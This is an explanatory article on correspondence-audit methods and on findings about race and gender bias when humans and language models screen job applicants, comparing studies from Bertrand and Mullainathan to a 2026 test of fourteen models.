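# Race, skin colour and gender bias in language models used for hiring and housing decisions

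## How researchers test whether a decision depends on race or gender

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a request. Employers can give one résumés and ask which applicants to interview. Landlords and lenders can use one to screen rental and mortgage applications, and people moving house ask chatbots which neighbourhood would suit them. US law forbids discrimination by race and sex in hiring and housing, so it matters whether a model's answer changes with a person's apparent race or gender. Most researchers who test this borrow a method that social scientists and government agencies have used on human decision-makers for at least fifty years.

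Comparing outcomes between groups gives only weak evidence of whether race affected a decision. Suppose a firm interviews a smaller share of its Black applicants than of its white ones. The difference could come from race or from something the hiring manager saw in the full applications that a researcher can't see in survey data, which has only a few details about schooling and experience. In an early attempt to solve this problem, researchers sent pairs of Black and white testers to real job interviews, after coaching them for days to dress and talk alike. But the testers in each pair still differed in other ways, they knew what the study was about, and the cost kept samples small.

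### The correspondence audit

Researchers can avoid most of those problems by inventing applicants on paper. In a correspondence audit, a researcher sends out applications that are identical except for a signal of identity, usually a name, and compares the decisions. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the best-known example and illustrates each step.

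The researchers began with real résumés from two job websites, removed the names, and swapped schools and employers between Boston and Chicago so that no real person's résumé was sent out. They sorted the altered résumés into a stronger and a weaker group before adding new names. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, picking those far more common in one racial group than in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, to guess the race of someone with that name. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people don't recognize them as Black names, even though the birth records show that they are distinctively Black.

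From July 2001 to May 2002, the team answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, usually sending four résumés to each, two strong and two weak. They randomly gave a Black-sounding name to one of the strong résumés and one of the weak ones. Employers' calls went to voicemail boxes.

Half of the 4,870 résumés had white-sounding names, and 9.65% of those led to an interview invitation, compared with 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The difference between the two rates, called the callback gap, was 3.20 percentage points. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé didn't close the gap. It raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names.

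Employers treated the white and Black names equally for about 88% of the advertisements, mostly because they called no one. They favoured the white names for 8.4% and the Black names for 3.5%. A single case of unequal treatment proves little about bias, because the four résumés sent to each employer differed in more than the names. Sending an employer the same résumé twice would have revealed the experiment, so the comparison is fair only on average, across many random assignments of names to résumés.

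Language models make such tests easier because a researcher can submit the same résumé in two separate requests, changing only the name, and the model has no record of the first when it processes the second. Two applications that differ only in the identity signal but receive different decisions form a discordant pair. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs, accepting only the white-named applicant in 30 and only the Black-named applicant in 10. In the other 960 pairs, both applicants receive the same decision, so the callback gap is (30 − 10) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 30 and the 10 should be about equal. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) check this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with McNemar's test, which for this example gives (|30 − 10| − 1)² / (30 + 10), or about 9.0. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than one time in twenty, so it is a poor explanation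 for a 30–10 split.

### The larger experiment, and a disputed number

Nearly twenty years after the Boston and Chicago study, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received up to four pairs of applications, spaced a day or two apart, with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name in every pair. First names also signalled sex, while age and several other details varied at random. The researchers recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

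In one experiment, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Papers on language models use this experiment as a benchmark for human decisions, but they report different racial gaps from it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap as 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give it as 1.6 points and describe that as the gap within an employer.

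The original supports 2.1. That is the average racial gap after adjusting for region, timing and the other résumé details (2.05 before rounding, and the raw difference is almost the same). Figures near 1.6 do turn up in the article and its appendix, but they measure other things:

- the spread of racial gaps from one company to another, by one of several estimates;
- the gap for a reference applicant, who is male, under 40, and has no associate degree and none of the optional résumé lines;
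- the mean company gap implied by an alternative statistical model in an appendix figure, which comes to 1.64.

The last is the closest in meaning, though it doesn't estimate a separate "within-employer" effect. Such an effect could hardly differ much from the overall one. Each job received almost equal numbers of Black and white names, so differences between employers can't create the gap. The choice of figure still affects comparisons, since a model with a 2.1-point gap would match human employers on one figure and look worse than them on the other.

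The averages also hide large differences between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but individual companies clearly favoured men or women. Clothing shops favoured women by about 6 percentage points, and wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by about 3. An audit of people or software can therefore find no average gender gap because opposite biases have cancelled out.

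Neither experiment followed applicants as far as a job offer, and both covered a limited range of jobs. But the general finding has wider support. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

### Two legal ideas and the impact ratio

In US discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. Kline and colleagues give an example of each from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law at work. Staff at two branches of a retail chain had allegedly told a man that the company didn't consider men for sales jobs, which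 would be disparate treatment. The agency also sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test, alleging that it had a disparate impact on women even though everyone took the same test.

A correspondence audit tests for disparate treatment by changing only the name on an application. If the decision changes, the name caused the change. The same design can miss disparate impact. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a program that deletes every name before scoring would pass this test, but other details in the application could still lower one group's scores.

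To assess disparate impact, regulators start by comparing groups' selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish this ratio, but its ordinance doesn't require them to do anything more if the ratio is low.

In an invented example, a screening program reviews 80 white and 50 Black applicants and passes 40 of the white applicants and 18 of the Black applicants on to an interview. The selection rates are 50% and 36%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 36% / 50%, or 0.72. Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If the program had passed 21 Black applicants instead of 18, their rate would have been 42% and the ratio 0.84, above the threshold.

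The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. One group may have been better qualified that year. The ratio can also depend heavily on the pass mark. Gaebler and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and with a pass mark of 3 the groups were nearly level. The estimates were imprecise, but they suggest that an employer could get a better ratio by changing the pass mark.

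Applying both measures to the two field experiments shows how differently they behave.

| Experiment | White names | Black names | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |

The gaps differ by only about a percentage point, but the ratios fall on opposite sides of the four-fifths line, largely because employers in the later experiment contacted far more people overall. A ratio of 0.92 would pass the four-fifths rule, even though the gap behind it is far too consistent to be chance. A passing ratio is therefore weak evidence that a screener ignores race, and readers also need the underlying rates.

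### What a name does and does not signal

A name experiment changes only the racial association of a name, which is different from both race and skin colour. That association depends on who tends to have the name and what people assume when they read it. Race is a social category that people claim for themselves and assign to others. Skin colour is a physical trait that varies widely within every racial group, and US employment law lists it separately from race.

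Bertrand and Mullainathan note that, strictly, their experiment measures the effect of how racial a name sounds. Many Black Americans have names that nobody would identify as Black, and the experiment doesn't show how employers treat their résumés. It also doesn't measure the effect of skin colour. No employer in either study saw a face, and a woman called Lakisha Washington may be light-skinned or dark-skinned. Researchers need pictures to measure the effect of skin colour itself, and they usually sort these with skin-tone scales. Most studies of language models use names, so most of the evidence on "racial bias" in these systems is about how they respond to names.

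Keita and colleagues note that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship. An employer who passes over Lakisha might be reacting to race, to a guess about her family's income, or to both. Two studies of human employers provide some evidence that class isn't the main explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between how often a first name got callbacks and how educated the mothers of children with that name were. If employers were inferring class from names, some names within a group should also do better than others, but Kline and colleagues couldn't detect a difference. These results don't rule out a general stereotype that links Black names with poverty.

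A language model may have learned finer associations with names than a busy recruiter would, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text in which those names appear. The list of Black surnames in the larger experiment includes Pierre and Francois, which may suggest Haitian descent, and Muhammad, which suggests a religion. The white list includes Yoder and Stoltzfus, which are common among the Amish. A researcher who reuses these lists to test a model is, at least sometimes, varying origin and religion along with race.

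Researchers can check whether models infer the intended race and gender from an applicant's profile. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models they tested to state each invented applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Keita and colleagues added memberships and languages to the names. The four models they tested almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic profiles, but identified the white profiles as white only 8% of the time, mostly answering that they couldn't tell. The experiment's comparison of white and Black applicants may therefore have been closer to a comparison of Black applicants with applicants whose race was unspecified.

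### Turning a language model's text into a decision

To audit a language model, a researcher has to turn its text into decisions that can be counted. The simplest way is to ask for a one-word answer. Gao and colleagues instruct the model to act as a hiring manager, give it a job posting and one candidate, and accept only "yes" or "no", with random variation in the output switched off. Gaebler and colleagues ask for a score from 1 to 5, which becomes a yes or no once someone sets a pass mark. If nearly everyone passes, real differences in scores don't show up in the decisions. To get a ranking, a researcher can put several candidates into one request and ask the model to order them. Another way is to use a model to convert the job description and each résumé into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and sort the résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job's. Keita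 and colleagues ask for a salary estimate, ten suitable job titles and a short written recommendation for the same person. A model may treat two applicants alike on one of these outputs and differently on another.

Researchers also cannot safely assume which way a model will lean, because the two stages of its training may have opposite effects. A model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. If that text links white-sounding names with good jobs, or men with management, the model can absorb the link without anyone intending it. In post-training, developers then shape how the model answers and behaves, partly to stop it from producing openly discriminatory replies. This could remove the absorbed bias, leave some of it in place, or overcorrect and favour the groups it was meant to protect. Gao and colleagues found that the direction of the gap reversed between model generations,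 and they suggest that changes in post-training are the reason. Gaebler and colleagues had already warned that this stage may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. The explanation is plausible, but both teams compared finished models. Testing it directly would mean giving the same applications to one model before and after post-training.

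## The first audits of résumé screening, 2023 to 2025

The first correspondence audits of chatbots produced conflicting results. Two early teams gave résumés to the same version of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then available free through ChatGPT. One team found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation, according to the review of earlier work in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*.

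Four larger studies from 2024 and 2025 also reached different results. In one, white men's names did better than Black men's names in every test. In another, most models rated Black applicants slightly higher than white ones. The four studies used different models, applications and kinds of output, so their results may not contradict each other.

### Screening as a search problem

An employer with thousands of applications can screen them roughly the way a search engine finds web pages. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated this kind of screening in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*.

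The job description serves as the search query, and the software ranks résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job's. The model doesn't generate any text about the applicant. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The software scales every embedding to length 1, multiplies the job's numbers by the résumé's entry by entry, and adds up the results. If embeddings had only two numbers, a job at (0.6, 0.8) and a résumé at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.96. A résumé at (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.80 and rank lower. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

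Wilson and Caliskan tested three open-weight models, E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters so that others can run and alter them. All three are based on Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, and SFR is a further-trained version of E5. Their developers trained them to give matching texts similar embeddings and unrelated texts dissimilar ones.

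The researchers used 554 public résumés and 571 real job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executive to secondary school teacher. They put a name at the top of each résumé to signal race and gender. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. The first name came from one of four lists of 20 names, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

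In an initial test of the method without names, résumés matched jobs in their own occupation better than jobs in other occupations, but their similarity scores were only 0.0437 higher on average. Even a small change in similarity caused by a name can therefore change an applicant's place in the ranking.

For each job description, the researchers then selected the 10% of résumés with the highest similarity. The 20 teachers' résumés, for example, each appeared under 80 names, giving 1,600 versions and 160 selections. If names made no difference, about 80 of the 160 should have Black names and about 80 white names. A chi-square test measures how far the actual split is from that. A split of 95 to 65 would give 15² / 80 + 15² / 80, or about 5.6. This is above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the split is unlikely to be chance. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each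 comparison. The table gives the share of tests in which the models significantly favoured each side.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's names and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
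| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

(The figures in the first row can't be exact shares of 27 tests, since two tests would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%. They may pool several cut-offs.)

Black men did worst by a wide margin. Researchers call a bias intersectional when it affects a group such as Black men in a way that the separate effects of race and gender don't explain. Comparing only Black with white names, or only men with women, would have hidden how much of the disadvantage fell on Black men.

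These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of tests, not of applicants. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a later summary for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, states that résumés with Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" against those with Black women's names. The figure means that Black men's names were significantly favoured in 4 of 27 tests. A group could lose all 27 tests even if its members were only slightly less likely to be selected.

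Women's names were favoured in more tests than men's among Black names and, narrowly, among white names, but men's names were favoured in more tests overall. These results can all hold because each comparison takes its top 10% from a different pool, and a count of significant tests ignores the size of each gap. Still, the overall preference for men is the least reliable result in the table.

### How common a name is

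The race result depended heavily on which white names the researchers chose. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 5.5 to 1, so for the main tests Wilson and Caliskan picked white first names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black ones in Dolma, a large public text dataset. They used Dolma because Mistral doesn't publish its own training data. When they repeated the race comparison with white names about as common as the Black names, the result reversed. The models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

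Neither set of names is clearly the right one. Real white applicants do tend to have more common names, so the first set is closer to what an employer's software would encounter. The second set, matched for frequency, better tests whether race matters apart from rarity. But the researchers repeated only the overall race and gender comparisons with the matched names, so the result for Black men, 27 losses out of 27, comes entirely from a comparison with more common white names. It could shrink or disappear with matched ones.

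The full version of the paper includes the name lists, which raise further doubts. The count for May presumably includes mentions of the month, and the count for Kenya mentions of the country. Three of the 20 names for Black men are Mohammad, Abdul and Ahmad. "Mohammad Williams" appears three times in Dolma, compared with more than 640,000 times for "John Williams", so the tests may have partly measured a reaction to religion or to an unusual pairing of first name and surname.

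Names also had more influence when the résumés contained less other information. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and job title, the share of tests with a significant gender gap rose from 63% to 85.2%. All of the increase came from tests that favoured women.

### Scoring résumés and writing them

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to assess résumés, which embedding models can only rank. They used ten résumés, each for a different occupation, that careers staff at the University of Pennsylvania had checked for realism. They put 32 names on them, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). To limit signals other than race and gender, they chose names that people associate with similar social classes and don't usually take for immigrants' names.

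The researchers asked for three scores from 1 to 100: how good the résumé was for the job, how likely the model would be to invite the person to an interview, and how likely it would be to hire them. They asked each question 50 times for every name and résumé, which produced 48,000 scores.

The gaps were small and depended on the question. When asked to rate the résumé, GPT-3.5 scored white names about 1.1 points above Asian names, 0.9 above Black names and 0.8 above Hispanic names. When asked about interviewing the candidate, it scored women about 0.3 points below men, which just missed statistical significance. When asked about hiring, it showed no significant overall effect of race or gender. The analysis also allowed for a separate effect for each combination of race and gender, but Armstrong and colleagues don't list one among their significant findings.

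The researchers do report some patterns by occupation. White names tended to do better in occupations where white workers are over-represented, and women's names did better only on the hiring question, in jobs that mostly women do. These patterns fit familiar stereotypes, but with only one résumé per occupation, they could reflect quirks of individual résumés rather than differences between occupations. The header could also affect the model's scores in unintended ways. The team had tried "Anonymous" and "Anonymized" in place of a name, hoping for a neutral baseline, but the two words got different scores.

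In a second experiment, Armstrong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only a name, told it that the person was applying for a job in the United States, and asked it to write the résumé. They collected 320 résumés and coded them by hand. Here the differences were much larger:

- Women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than men's, and résumés for Asian names had nearly 18 months less than the comparison group's.
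- Of the 80 résumés for Asian names, 15 included education and work in Asia. Three for Hispanic names included education and work in Mexico. None for white or Black names had any foreign experience.
- The model gave most engineering and computing jobs to men, especially Asian men, and gave no engineering jobs to anyone with a Black name.

One generated résumé for a Hispanic woman included an unrequested section stating that she held a green card. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that biases can be latent in a model even when its scores look nearly even. That seems right, although a model given only a name almost has to guess the rest, so any association with that name can shape the whole résumé. A recruiter's screening tool uses a real work history, so the generated résumés are poor evidence of how large its errors would be. They are more relevant to an applicant who asks a chatbot to draft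 a CV from a few details.

### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

An experiment with many more than ten résumés could detect smaller effects. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés. They downloaded 1,250 real résumés for each of 20 entry-level jobs and extracted the work histories, education and skills. They combined these at random into new résumés and gave each one a name that signalled a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. Each group had about 90,000 résumés, so differences in quality between the groups should have averaged out.

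The model saw a short instruction naming the job, followed by the résumé, and returned a score from 0 to 100. An and colleagues estimated the effect of identity with the regression

Score = α + γ + β × Identity + θ × X + ε

where α and γ allow for differences between jobs and between US states, X stands for other details such as years of education, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The number of interest is β, the change in score that goes with a given identity when everything else is equal. The table gives β for each group relative to white men. It also shows how each group's chance of passing would change if an employer accepted scores of 80 or more, a mark that about 35% of the résumés reached.

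| Group | Score compared with white men | Chance of passing compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

Averaged over both genders, Black applicants scored 0.074 points lower than white applicants, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. But a Black name raised women's scores by 0.156 points (0.379 − 0.223) and lowered men's by 0.303 points.

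An average gap of a third of a point out of 100 would matter little to most applicants, but it could mean that some Black men lost an interview. GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so the gap could arise if about 6 in every 100 Black men scored five points lower and everyone else's score stayed the same. Only those whose lower score took them below the pass mark would lose the interview.

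An and colleagues re-estimated the result on 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the data, and consistently found higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men. Both patterns held in jobs with many women or Black workers and in jobs with few, and they persisted when the instruction included a full job advertisement, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. The advantage for women was larger for applicants from California and New York, and the penalty for Black men was larger for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues treat this geographic difference as only suggestive because it compares two Democratic-voting states with three Republican-voting ones.

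In 2025 the team published an expanded version that added four models: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary for the economics site VoxDev, reports that all five models gave women higher scores. The researchers write in one place that most of the models scored Black men below white men, but in another that all five did. They suggest two possible causes, neither of which the experiment tests: stereotypes of Black men in the training text, and post-training that overcorrected some biases while introducing others.

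*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) supports the finding on gender. It examined ten models and found that seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare.

### Real applications for teaching posts

Gaebler and colleagues used 801 teaching applications that they obtained from a large Texas school district through a public records request. These were far richer than résumés assembled from random parts, which leave out much of what a real employer would see. Each contained a résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded answers to interview questions on subjects such as teaching experience and classroom situations.

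The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They changed the name, the title (Mr or Ms) and any third-person pronouns. They replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, picked at random, because a historically Black college or a women's college would have indicated the applicant's race or gender. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. The names came from North Carolina's voter register. For each group, the researchers chose 20 pairs of first and last names that were most typical of it according to a statistical model.

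The instructions required more reasoning than the other teams' did. The model first wrote a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, then rated professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, and then gave an overall hiring rating on the same scale.

The 2024 version of the study covered eight models. The published paper, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covered eleven. Its supplemental material lists four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), five from Anthropic (Claude Instant, Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two from Mistral (Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B).

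The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than white applicants, though the gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. If a school had hired everyone above a given cutoff, hiring rates would have differed between groups by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cutoff. Of the eleven results, the one for Mixtral 8x7B is less reliable because the model failed to give a usable rating in about a quarter of cases, and it failed more often for Asian applicants than for white ones.

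Gaebler and colleagues also tested, on GPT-3.5 only, whether details of their set-up explained the pattern. They reworded the instructions four times by translating them into another language and back. They removed the written summary in one run and the interview transcripts in another. Since the Texas district is unusually diverse, they replaced its name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. The model still favoured women and minority applicants each time.

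### Why the results conflict, above all on Black men

The results for Black men conflict partly because the teams calculated different things. Wilson and Caliskan compared Black men directly with white men, as did An and colleagues. The analysis that Gaebler and colleagues describe has one term for race and one for gender, but none for the combination. Suppose a model rated Black women 0.3 points above white women and Black men 0.1 points below white men. That analysis would show an average advantage of 0.1 points for Black applicants and hide the penalty for Black men. Models could therefore favour Black applicants overall, as Gaebler and colleagues found, and still penalise Black men. They would have to report the eight groups separately to rule this out.

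The calculation doesn't explain why the teams also disagree about race overall. One likely reason is the type of model. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested started from a version of Mistral 7B trained only to predict text, and their further training mainly taught them to match documents. The chatbots in the other studies had been through post-training. If post-training overcorrected for bias, the chatbots would favour minority applicants, whereas the embedding models favour white ones. The Mistral 7B chatbot that Gaebler and colleagues tested is from the same family as the embedding models but didn't show a comparable preference for white names. That fits the explanation, but the two studies also differed in nearly everything else.

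The type of model doesn't fully explain why the results differ, because three of the four teams tested GPT-3.5 and each found a different pattern. Armstrong and colleagues found that it slightly favoured white names and, if anything, men. An and colleagues found that it favoured women and penalized Black men. Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and every minority group. Gao and colleagues later gave more than a dozen models the same test and found that GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names. OpenAI released several versions under the same name (Armstrong and colleagues used one from November 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues one from January 2024), so some of the disagreement could come from changes to the model. The rest must come from the applications, the names or the question.

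Bias may depend on the occupation. Gaebler and colleagues studied only teachers, while An and colleagues studied only entry-level jobs and warn that their results may not extend to skilled or managerial work. Teaching was one of only two occupations in which any of Wilson and Caliskan's models favoured Black names in the main test. A model might well have different associations with Black male teachers than with Black male warehouse workers, but none of the teams tested the same applicants for both kinds of job.

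The choice of names may also explain why the results differ. Wilson and Caliskan reversed their result on race by switching to less common white names, and the other teams drew their lists from other sources without matching them for frequency in this way. The strength of the signal also varied. The Texas applications were long documents with a name, titles and pronouns scattered through them, whereas in the embedding tests the researchers changed only the first name at the top.

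The results could also depend on language and country. Armstrong and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Lippens, who asked GPT in Dutch about applicants for jobs in the Netherlands. Lippens found a preference for Dutch names and no overall gender bias, but the effect of gender varied with ethnicity.

Finally, "100% of tests" and "1.4 percentage points" can't be compared directly because they come from different kinds of output. When an embedding model is used to select the top 10% of applicants, they compete with one another, so a tiny but consistent difference in similarity can decide every close case. A chatbot that scores applicants one at a time can give most of them the same score. Rating and ranking can give different results even within one model.

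Two very different experiments agree on Black men, which is some evidence of a real pattern. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because one result rests on names that weren't matched for frequency and the other is a gap of a third of a point. Later evidence also suggests that the pattern isn't universal. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black applicants, but the averages for Black women and Black men were nearly identical, at 6.80 and 6.78. The researchers found no sign that the effect of race depended on gender. Choosing a job is a different task from screening applicants, so this doesn't refute the earlier findings.

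The four audits produced conflicting results, and they used different models, applications, names and outputs. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and the published results can't separate them. Finding the cause would require a study that changes one thing at a time. It would give the same résumés, under both common and rare names, to an embedding model and a chatbot built from the same base, and report results for Black men and Black women separately.

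These four studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, Claude models up to 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and three embedding models. All are now obsolete, so the results are evidence about the systems of 2023 and 2024. However, companies can still run the open-weight models on their own machines, and a screening product that a vendor built on one of them in 2024 may still use it.

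## Fourteen models given the same hiring test

In 2026 Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models the same test, which removes most of the differences that make the early audits hard to compare. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5, favoured white names and men's names. None of the later models clearly did, and most of them favoured Black names and women's names. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training reversed the bias. Their measurements are solid, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

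The researchers started with 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, sampled to match the mix of companies in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, and dropped the few with missing details. For each remaining job they invented four pairs of candidates, making 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. To test for gender bias, the researchers wrote each candidate in four versions (a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman) and compared men with women of the same race, which made 48,048 pairs.

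Each request contained one candidate's profile, the company, the job title, the job location and the date of the advertisement. It didn't describe the job's duties or requirements. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Many newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Gao and colleagues switched this off for OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

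### The GPT-3.5 result by hand

GPT-3.5 accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs, it gave both candidates the same answer. The callback gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the same as the gap among human employers in the field experiment.

McNemar's test, which checks whether such a split could easily be luck, uses only the 1,396 discordant pairs, because a pair with two identical decisions can't favour anyone. If names made no difference on balance, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. In 1,396 tosses a fair coin gives 698 heads on average, and about 95% of the time the count is within 37 of that. Here it is 255 away. The formula turns this distance into a single number:

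(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The usual threshold is 3.84, so luck is not a plausible explanation. (Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers.) But the statistic doesn't measure the size of the gap. The same 953 and 443 would also give 185.6 in a sample of a million pairs, where the gap would be only 0.05 percentage points.

The test also treats every pair as independent, although four pairs share each job and may produce similar results. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 jobs at random from their sample, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and 95% of the results fell between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

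GPT-3.5 was also lenient, accepting 91% of all candidates, so it must have rejected about 8% of those with white names and 10% of those with Black names. A Black name therefore raised the chance of rejection by roughly a quarter, but the impact ratio would be about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold.

### The later models

In the table, positive gaps favour white names or men's names, and negative gaps favour Black names or women's names. Gaps in brackets are too close to zero to rule out chance. The third column comes from the race test.

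| Model | Year | Share accepted | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
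| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

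Three of the smaller gaps are doubtful. Fourteen independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false alarm about half the time, even if no model had any bias. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this, the race gaps of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast and the gender gap of Gemma 4 are no longer significant, while the other significant gaps remain so.

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in the table, favouring women by 5.80 percentage points. Because it accepted only a quarter of candidates, about 22% of men and 28% of women, this gap gives an impact ratio of 0.79 for men. No other result in the study would fall below the four-fifths threshold. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, a third as much, and would pass easily.

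A model with a gap near zero may still have responded to the name. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total, but these split almost evenly, 871 to 904. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in nearly 12% of pairs. Some names may help and others hurt, with the effects cancelling out across each group. Some of the differences may also be noise, since commercially hosted models can answer the same request differently even with random variation switched off. Sending identical requests twice would separate noise from the effects of names, but Gao and colleagues treat the answers as fixed.

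GPT-oss-120b's race result deserves particular caution. The model accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the jobs and the instructions were the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison within each test is still fair, but something other than the candidates changed between the tests.

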